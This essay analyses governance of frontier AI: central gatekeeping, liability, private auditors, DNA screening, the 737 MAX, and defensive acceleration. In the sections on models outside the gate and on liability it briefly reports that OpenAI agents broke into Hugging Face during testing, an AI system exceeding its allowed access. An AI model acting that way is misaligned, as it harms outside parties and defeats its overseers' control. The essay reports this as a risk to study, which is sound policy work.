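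Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations, warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The letter does concede that some parts of the framework may need to stay secret. Semafor reports that another group, Protect Democracy, has sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it.

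All this shows that favouritism would be easy, but it doesn't show that any has happened. No small developer is publicly known to have lost a release because of the framework, and Anthropic, one of the largest companies, has received the harshest treatment so far. The framework also reportedly excludes open-weight models, which spares many smaller laboratories from review. Some of them still dislike the exclusion, because customers may prefer a model that the government has approved.

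Rasser treats the risk of capture as a reason to create a formal agency. The tip that led to the June order against Anthropic came from Amazon's chief executive, and Rasser argues that acting on a competitor's private report was already a form of capture. On this view, a formal agency could only improve on a system where results depend on who can reach a cabinet secretary. The argument is persuasive against informal gatekeeping but less persuasive as a defence of agencies, because a company that can reach a cabinet secretary can also reach an agency.

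### Who defines the emergency?

A gatekeeper might also misuse its power deliberately, and the threat of catastrophe would be a convincing excuse. Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn in *Democratising Risk* that the study of human extinction could be open to *securitisation*, in which politicians present a problem as a threat to survival so that the usual limits on their power no longer seem to apply.

They are especially worried about who defines the threat. They call the field elitist, meaning that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce the group of people who influence it. Its leading approach combines three beliefs that they think few people share: that humanity should explore "posthuman" forms of life, that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers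 accepted consequentialism, the much broader view that actions are right or wrong because of their results.

These beliefs can affect what counts as a catastrophe. In Bostrom's early work, a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much technical progress would therefore count as one. An agency with a duty to prevent existential catastrophes under this definition might feel obliged to force technology forward.

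Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view can still be correct. The case for a gatekeeper also doesn't depend on these beliefs. Bostrom's vulnerable world paper defines devastation mainly by deaths and economic collapse, which nearly everyone wants to avoid whatever they think of posthumans. Cremer and Kemp's argument is a better reason to let ordinary citizens help write a gatekeeper's mandate than to have no gatekeeper. The citizens' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped write such a mandate for genetic engineering.

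Other critics of Bostrom's paper doubt that a state with the power to prevent a catastrophe would use it for that. Economists have criticised farm subsidies for generations, yet most governments keep them because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A government that could watch everyone might likewise use the cameras mainly to stay in office. Bostrom's defenders reply that people often misread the paper as recommending total surveillance. The paper's caveats support this reply, but the misreading is understandable, since Bostrom does write that general protection against easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The reply also doesn't answer the critics' main point, which is that those who hold the power to prevent catastrophes may not choose to use it that way.

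Central bodies have abused such power before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US Energy Secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

The acceptable risk of abuse depends on how much harm a gatekeeper would prevent. Suppose it would cut the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years from 2% to 1%, and that lasting tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The gatekeeper is then worth having only if it adds less than two percentage points to the chance of tyranny. Nobody can measure either change in probability, so people with similar values can reasonably disagree. But the risk of tyranny must depend on the gatekeeper's powers,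 and the power to delay an AI model would help a tyrant much less than a camera on every citizen. The Oppenheimer case suggests that a body like this is more likely to punish critics and rivals than to impose tyranny.

### Models outside the gate

Even an honest and competent national gatekeeper cannot stop a foreign company. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

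The company released the model's weights publicly on 4 November, and by early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with the weights can now try to train the missing material back in.

The American framework apparently does not try to cover such models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption on 5 August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Nolan notes that the framework seems to leave out the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most. The exemption also creates an odd incentive, because a developer can avoid review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

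Extending the gatekeeper's reach would be difficult. Rigsby reports in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* that the companies opposing restrictions include Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. A U.S. ban on publishing weights would bind American developers but not foreign ones such as Moonshot. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host a foreign model, but it could not stop a criminal abroad from downloading it.

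Some dangers arise before any release. According to Nolan, the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents involved an unreleased model. A gatekeeper that examined only finished products would have missed it. The framework may partly address this, because it reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, but a company could have been using the model for months before the review starts.

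Central gatekeeping that misses some models can still be worthwhile if it covers the most dangerous ones. The strongest models are American, and the best open-weight models trail them by some months, so holding back an American model can delay criminals' access to its abilities by roughly that long, but it can't do much more. Meanwhile, customers who tire of waiting may switch to a Chinese model.

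### Can a better design answer the objections?

Several proposals would give AI oversight a firmer legal basis. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a plan by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require Department of Energy testing before release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes giving the decision to the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the campaign group ControlAI wants an independent regulator. The two most detailed designs are Rasser's agency and the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The table compares these two, using Rasser's article and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

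| | Rasser's agency | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 30 days, with outside validation and written findings | None, but licensed outside assessors continually examine the largest developers |
| Emergency power | Temporary order after a 72-hour review | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company |
| Expiry | Order lapses if the agency misses its deadlines; full written decision due within 30 days | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
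| Burden of proof | On the government | On the government |
| Appeal | Courts | Expedited hearing, then federal court |
| Leadership | Fixed, staggered terms | Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary |

Both designs would make it harder for officials to act on a rumour, because they would have to write down a reason that a court could examine. In June officials gave Anthropic no details of their concern. Rasser also sets out remedies short of a shutdown, which would give a developer something specific to fix. A minor flaw in a model's safeguards might require only a patch and monitoring, and a moderate one might mean narrower access.

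The time limits offer less protection than they seem to. A provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act could together last 135 days, which might be longer than a model stays ahead of its competitors. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 would have ended well before the first order expired. Courts are slow as well. Anthropic waited about five months for a ruling against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Judicial review may discourage officials from repeating an abuse, but it will often come too late to help the company that suffered the first one. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction, which could be quicker if Congress agreed.

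The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap. It would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines partly as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. But an official who cited a lesser national security concern could presumably still try the export-control law that the Commerce Department used in June. The Act would also give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order.

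The testing centre already faces this sort of political control, because its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Rasser's fixed terms are meant to protect an agency's leaders from such control, but they help only if presidents respect them. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms had ended.

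Published criteria would do more to prevent favouritism. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners and that independent research centres assess the standards for testing models. Rasser would add public findings, rules on conflicts of interest, and several competing outside evaluators. But competing evaluators may be lenient to win business. The FRONTIER Act would create this risk by having each of the largest developers hire its own assessor, though Congress's auditor would report every year on whether the assessors were independent. Assigning assessors to developers at random would be a simple improvement.

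Review deadlines work only if there are enough assessors to meet them. Rasser puts the testing centre's staff at about 30. If each 30-day review occupied five people, the centre could run six at once, or about 73 a year. If developers submitted 100 models and major updates a year, it would have to rush, let some through unexamined or miss its deadlines. Rasser recognises the problem and cites a proposal for $100 million a year. Outside evaluators would also help, provided that they trained new people instead of hiring them away from the government. Someone bears the consequences when a deadline is missed. Rasser's emergency orders lapse, so the product could go ahead by default, as new drugs could until 1962 and new chemicals could until 2016. If products were instead blocked until the government decided, developers would have to wait, as drug companies did for years.

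Neither design does much to get local knowledge to the central body. The FRONTIER Act would collect reports of serious incidents from developers and the public, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that it does not protect whistleblowers, the employees most likely to know what a company has left out of its reports. The act would also override parts of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, leaving fewer independent bodies to watch the same companies.

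Congress may not pass any of these proposals soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached a full House vote by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

To extend a gatekeeper's reach abroad, Rasser proposes that allies first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and eventually align their export controls. He would start with an existing network of ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. This would spare companies and scarce assessors from repeating the same review in each country, but a model that one country wrongly approved would be approved in all fourteen. The safest version would have a second country recheck a sample of approvals. The September request to keep new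 models from Britain's institute, which the White House soon dropped, won't have made allies more willing to rely on American reviews. The arrangement would still not cover China or open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

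## Can many independent bodies share the work of assessment?

Sharing the work among many bodies can make assessment far more reliable or far less reliable, depending largely on whether a product must satisfy all of them or only one.

### Successive and alternative checks

Suppose, for illustration, that a hazardous product must pass three independent checks, each of which catches 80% of hazards. Each check misses 20%, so only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of hazards get past all three. A single check that catches 95% would miss 5%, so the three weaker checks together do better.

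Now suppose a developer needs only one approval and may ask as many checkers as it likes. The unilateralist's curse then applies, because a single mistaken approval is enough. Even if each checker catches 95% of hazards, the chance that at least one of fourteen approves a hazardous product is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If checkers share and honour each other's refusals, the developer gets only one attempt and the chance falls to 5%.

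Successive checks cost more and block more good products. If each of three checkers wrongly refuses 5% of safe products, together they refuse 14%. Adding checkers also helps less if they all make the same mistakes. If existing tests can't detect 5% of hazards, at least that 5% will get through however many checkers run the tests. But shared mistakes also make it less useful to shop around for a lenient checker, since fourteen checkers running an identical test will mostly give the same answer.

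### Ostrom's overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered much of the evidence that many overlapping authorities can govern well. She called this *polycentric governance*, in which many decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another.

Some of that evidence came from studies of policing. Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge small American police forces into large ones, which they expected to be more efficient. Ostrom and her colleagues compared forces and found that small and medium-sized ones generally patrolled at least as well as large ones, often for less money. Crime laboratories, however, did benefit from being large.

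In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes people who manage a shared resource themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official counted the cows, fined anyone who sent too many, and kept half of each fine. The villagers thus did their own assessing and paid for it partly from the fines. Nobody accredited them, though Ostrom found that such arrangements last longer when higher authorities accept the users' right to make rules. Penalties in the successful cases usually started small and grew with repeated offences.

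Small penalties work when offences are small and people can learn from them, but they are much less useful against a single act that kills a million people. Local monitoring is also harder than it is for villagers counting cows, because a hospital can't see whether the AI model it uses could help design a pathogen. Ostrom's work, including the police studies, therefore supports the same division of work as Hayek's argument, in which many local bodies watch daily use and a few well-equipped laboratories do the difficult tests. American genetic engineering had a similar arrangement, in which local biosafety committees applied NIH rules.

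A 2009 paper by Ostrom on climate change lists inadequate certification, gaming and free-riding among the problems of polycentric systems. A developer choosing among AI assessors might exploit all three.

### A market in regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments should regulate AI through private companies. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.) It would work like this:

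1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that outcome.
3. Each AI company must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients, checks that they follow them, and penalises those that don't.
5. The government monitors the regulators' results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

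The main attraction of using many independent bodies is capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for compulsory testing by the US government's centre, under which developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. It concludes that the requirement would be only as binding as the centre's capacity allowed. Private regulators could charge their clients enough to hire more testers as the number of models grew, and could pay higher salaries than a government can. They would also have a commercial reason to invent quicker tests.

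But companies would choose their own regulator, and would be tempted to choose a lenient one. Something similar happened with credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. The US government recognised a few private rating agencies, and banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that got Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Leniency was one cause, and another was the agencies' shared, mistaken belief that house prices would not fall nationwide.

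Hadfield and Clark would guard against lenient regulators by letting the government withdraw their licences when results are poor. This should work for self-driving cars, because they crash often enough for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's. It would work much less well for catastrophes. If a lenient regulator raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its clients from 0.1% to 1%, they would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, and it would need some expert assessors of its own to do that.

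A version of the idea has since developed under the name *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that check AI systems against safety goals and certify those that pass. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have the state's attorney general designate such bodies and withdraw the designation from unsatisfactory ones. Certification would be voluntary. The original bill gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

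That reward may attract developers who would otherwise avoid scrutiny, but it also removes a second check. If a certifier mistakenly approves a dangerous model, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things left that might make the developer careful. A weaker reward would keep more of that threat. For example, a court could treat certification as one piece of evidence of reasonable care.

### Outside auditors and the White House accord

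An auditor examines whether a company's own safety controls work, and usually has no power to stop a release. American developers have promised to hire some. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text that Trump published on his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

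1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

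The accord had no dates until 3 December, when Ashley Gold of Semafor reported that the companies had agreed on some with the government's AI task force. In the report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), Gold calls the accord "nonbinding" but writes that the meeting "adds heft" to it. The White House published the commitments that evening. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

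These are meant to be successive checks, which is the better structure. If the last three layers were independent and each caught 80% of the failures in a company's controls, only 0.8% would escape. But they are not independent, because the company employs the internal team, pays the auditor, and supplies most of the information that the board committee sees. The company also picks its auditor, so that check is a choice among alternatives.

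The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets companies decide how much oversight they get. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves several questions open.

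One open question is who checks the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless someone sets rules for the profession. Both writers work for firms that might gain business from such rules, but good independent evidence supports their concerns.

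Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with several hundred of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

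Random assignment could remove auditors' reason to be inaccurate on purpose, but it would not make AI audits accurate, because testing an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke. The six companies could adopt it without waiting for Congress by paying into one fund that assigned auditors to each of them.

Self-policing has worked elsewhere when a regulator stood behind it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every reactor and report to the company that runs it. They criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant. The institute then pressed the company's board directly, and its leading executives left. The companies believed that an accident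 at one plant could ruin them all, which is why Rees (1994) titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

AI developers have some of the same motive, since one catastrophe could bring severe restrictions on everyone, but no regulator has clear legal power to shut down a model. The administration has forced models offline anyway, and its task force told developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. Companies may therefore treat a nonbinding promise as binding, but then the threat of an unpredictable central order would be enforcing it.

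### Protecting outsiders who find flaws

Auditors examine what their contracts allow. Outside researchers and ordinary users try things that nobody thought to put in a contract. But a company's terms of service may forbid their experiments, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose that developers promise not to punish good-faith research.

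A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), describes how reporting might then work. A researcher uses a standard form to state which system has the flaw and how to reproduce it. The developer receives the report through a programme with published rules, much as software companies do. The report also goes to other developers whose models may have the same flaw, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's.

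The assessors in this scheme pay for their own work unless a developer offers rewards, and they don't need accreditation because anyone can repeat the experiment. If the developer ignores a report, the assessor can publish it after a reasonable delay. The threat of publication works for embarrassing flaws, but it is a poor threat when the flaw is a way to get help with a biological weapon, because publishing it would cause the harm the assessor wanted to prevent.

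Open reporting would also bring AI developers the kind of worthless reports that already burden software maintainers. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, stopped paying rewards for reporting flaws because of such reports.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse for evaluations of AI. Without running every test itself, such a body could collect results from several laboratories, ask one to repeat a surprising result from another, and tell them all when a developer had already failed a test elsewhere, which would make it hard to shop around for a lenient tester. The Gujarat experiment showed why public money or a levy on all developers would be a better source of funds than fees from individual developers. But a clearinghouse could not stop a model from going on sale, so a bad result would matter only if customers, insurers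 or a regulator acted on it.

### Making developers pay for harm

Under a liability system, a developer can release a product without prior approval, but a court can make it pay if the product injures someone. The developer therefore has a reason to assess the risks beforehand, and officials don't have to examine every product. If the law also requires insurance, the insurer becomes a second assessor, since it has to set a premium and may refuse to cover a careless client.

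In 1866, when exploding boilers were killing large numbers of people, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting the boilers it insured. Factory owners paid for the inspections through their premiums. Boilers suited this arrangement because there were many of them and they failed fairly often, which let the insurer learn what made a boiler dangerous.

AI is harder to insure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Developers face uncertainty too. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. If that suit succeeds, other developers will have a stronger reason to contain their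 agents during tests.

The larger problem is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. Imagine a developer worth $1 trillion whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worth it for the public but not for the company. Insurance solves this only if insurers can cover the whole loss, which American nuclear insurers could not do in 1957.

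Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests collecting some of the money earlier. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. In the example, if near misses were ten times as common as catastrophes, adding $900 billion to the damages for each would make up the missing $9 billion of expected loss. The method is demanding, since a court would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened and then order a payment that might bankrupt the company. But even much smaller awards would make near misses expensive, and developers would not have to wait for approval. The method has little effect on a developer that is already nearly bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts.

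### Companies that check orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research. Many compare each order with lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, trained staff examine the order, and the company may refuse it. The US government has asked companies to do this since 2010, and to report worrying orders to the FBI.

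DNA synthesis screening is an existing form of decentralised oversight against a catastrophic hazard. Private suppliers assess the orders and bear the cost, but most of them don't need accreditation. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. All members agree to screen orders, and some companies outside the group also screen. Free software from two non-profit organisations, SecureDNA and IBBIS, has lowered the cost of screening, though a company still needs people to review flagged orders.

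Screening can miss dangerous orders, but the share of the market that screens matters more than the quality of each check. Suppose that suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of dangerous ones, while the rest check nothing. A customer who picked a supplier at random would get a dangerous order filled 24% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). Raising the detection rate to 99% would lower that only to 21%, whereas having every supplier screen at the existing standard would lower it to 5%. The chance would be higher if refused customers tried again, and suppliers don't routinely tell one another whom they have refused.

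Screening needs staff and slows each order, so competition favours suppliers who don't screen. A 2024 American framework was meant to correct this by restricting federally funded researchers to suppliers who screen, but privately funded buyers could still go elsewhere. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and make it enforceable, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would legally require suppliers to screen. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed compulsory screening as part of its Biotech Act.

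Benchtop synthesis machines also weaken the system, because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without an outside supplier seeing the order. The 2024 framework therefore also covered the machines' manufacturers, who can check their customers and build screening into the machine. That moves the check from each piece of DNA to the sale of the equipment. The manufacturer has to predict how a buyer will behave for years, and the machine may later change hands.

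Gene synthesis companies deserve credit for building a useful system with almost no legal compulsion, but they cannot by themselves close the gap left by suppliers who stay out. Closing it requires someone with authority over the whole market and, because DNA is easy to ship abroad, over several countries' markets.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators are central gatekeepers that delegate much of their work. No new airliner can carry passengers in the United States without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing employed about 1,500 of these authorised checkers, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

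The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilots' training did not. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

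Boeing's delegates had a conflict of interest. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who answered felt undue pressure from the company, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee. The delegates and Boeing's designers counted as two checks but had the same employer, the same deadlines and much the same information. The accord's internal safety teams will be in a similar position, so the outside auditor's independence is especially important.

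Delegation explains only part of the disaster. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. As the central gatekeeper, the agency had its own assessment and full power to ground the aircraft, but it let the MAX keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. Delegation also has a long record of success. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, and the FAA was delegating heavily throughout.

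Other countries' regulators had relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, so one agency's mistake spread around the world. But each regulator could ground the aircraft within its own territory. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, European regulators followed on 12 March, and the FAA acted only on 13 March. European officials then examined the repaired aircraft themselves before letting it return. Relying on a shared first approval saved a lot of work, and the damage when it proved wrong was limited because each regulator could still refuse the aircraft.

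### What one body would still have to do

Decentralised assessment still needs someone to accredit the assessors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and did not expose the fraud that destroyed Enron the following year. In response, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can ban them. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits it examined. The board picks risky audits to inspect, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, AI auditors whom nobody inspects are unlikely to make fewer mistakes than financial auditors, who are inspected and have a century of practice behind them.

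Somebody must also keep a record of refusals. American hospitals have to consult a national data bank before they let a doctor practise, so that a surgeon disciplined by one hospital can't move to another without the new hospital finding out. AI assessors could do the same with models. Hospitals may still hire a doctor who appears in the data bank, which is sensible, because if one refusal were always final, every mistaken refusal would become a ban. A refused developer could appeal to two more assessors, assigned at random and shown the reasons for the refusal, and could release the model only if both approved. If each assessor is independently wrong 5% of the time, allowing this appeal would raise the chance of approving a hazardous model from 5% to about 5.2% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05²) and reduce the chance of blocking a safe one from 5% to about 0.5%.

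Enforcement is the hardest function to divide among independent bodies. Voluntary systems cannot bind a DNA supplier or an AI developer who declines to join, so the enforcing body has to cover the whole market. That body could still leave the judging of products to accredited assessors, require proof of their approval, and penalise anyone who released a product without it.

That would add less to a government's power than letting it decide each release, but it would not remove the danger of abuse. Officials who wanted to block a rival's model could withdraw, or threaten to withdraw, the accreditation of an assessor who had approved it. Fixed criteria and a right of appeal would matter as much for the assessors as for the developers. Countries could also share accreditation, as when several countries' aviation regulators each kept the power to reject an aircraft that the FAA had passed.

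## Can stronger defences make prior approval unnecessary?

Prior approval requires somebody, whether one body or many, to examine each new hazard. Stronger defences can make whole classes of hazard less harmful, including hazards that nobody has examined. A hospital that filters its air, for example, gains some protection against undiscovered viruses. If enough defences worked like this, a lag in assessment would matter less, because the hazards that assessors missed would do less damage.

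### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the best-known version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. Like Bostrom, he wants people to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, but he adds that the protection must not depend on giving a small group a lot of power.

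Buterin thinks that easy defence and political freedom support each other. Switzerland can leave much of its government to its cantons partly because mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may never give up power.

Many of his proposals are specific. To protect against pandemics, he wants filtered indoor air, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, monitoring of sewage for new diseases, and open-source vaccines that local factories can make. He aims for people everywhere to have a vaccine or other protection within a month of an outbreak. For computers, he favours secure chips, browsers that isolate one application from another, and physical keys to replace passwords. He also wants tools that counter deception, such as Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when users who normally disagree both find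 it helpful.

None of these defences has to be perfect. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades because buildings already filter their air and 60% of people put on a mask or stay at home when a pocket tester detects the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtering halves that to 1.5, and 60% of people then cut the infections they cause by 60%, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks.

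Buterin admits that defence doesn't work everywhere, since people don't want to wear body armour all the time. He also takes hope from the response to smog and the hole in the ozone layer, but in both cases people repaired the damage over decades, after it had become obvious. A sudden catastrophe might leave no time for such repairs.

In his 2025 essay he accepts a related criticism from AI safety researchers, that if AI far more capable than people is only a few years away, the world can't build all these defences in time and must also slow the dangerous technology. He first suggests legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, so that they have a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would require large AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. By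 withholding their signatures, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The second measure is also an extreme form of central gatekeeping, since three bodies would hold an off switch for a whole industry. It would be hard to use for favouritism, because the signatures would keep either every chip running or none. But any one body could stop everything, so if each had a 2% chance a year of refusing without good reason, the yearly chance of a needless shutdown would be about 6%. Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, so his wanting such a switch in reserve is good evidence that defence alone may not be enough against very powerful AI.

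### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach similar conclusions from a much less dramatic view of AI. They expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, and want policy to focus on *resilience*, which means acting in advance to make shocks less likely to cause harm and to reduce any harm they do cause. They doubt that anyone can identify most of AI's risks before people use it, a difficulty that also weakens prior approval.

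They oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can have powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to become increasingly intrusive to enforce a limit. A limit could also make failures worse. If thousands of services relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, legal protection for researchers, and support for defenders to adopt AI. They think these measures would help however AI develops. They also favour open models and competing regulators, but concede that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

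The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argued that AI is too unusual for this approach. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They count a government action as more extraordinary if it is precautionary, restricts toolmakers instead of attackers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. (The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 fits all three descriptions.) They point out that for years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws faster than people can, by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Although anyone could download fuzzers, they became mainly tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which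 now protects online banking.

The fuzzer precedent is encouraging, but fuzzers helped most where somebody had time to fix the bugs they found. In 2026, the volunteers who maintain open-source software could not keep up with Anthropic's bug reports. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and face real danger.

They also plausibly explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. If they are right, a lag could lead to central control even where better defences would have worked, which would support the descriptive claim but not the prescriptive one.

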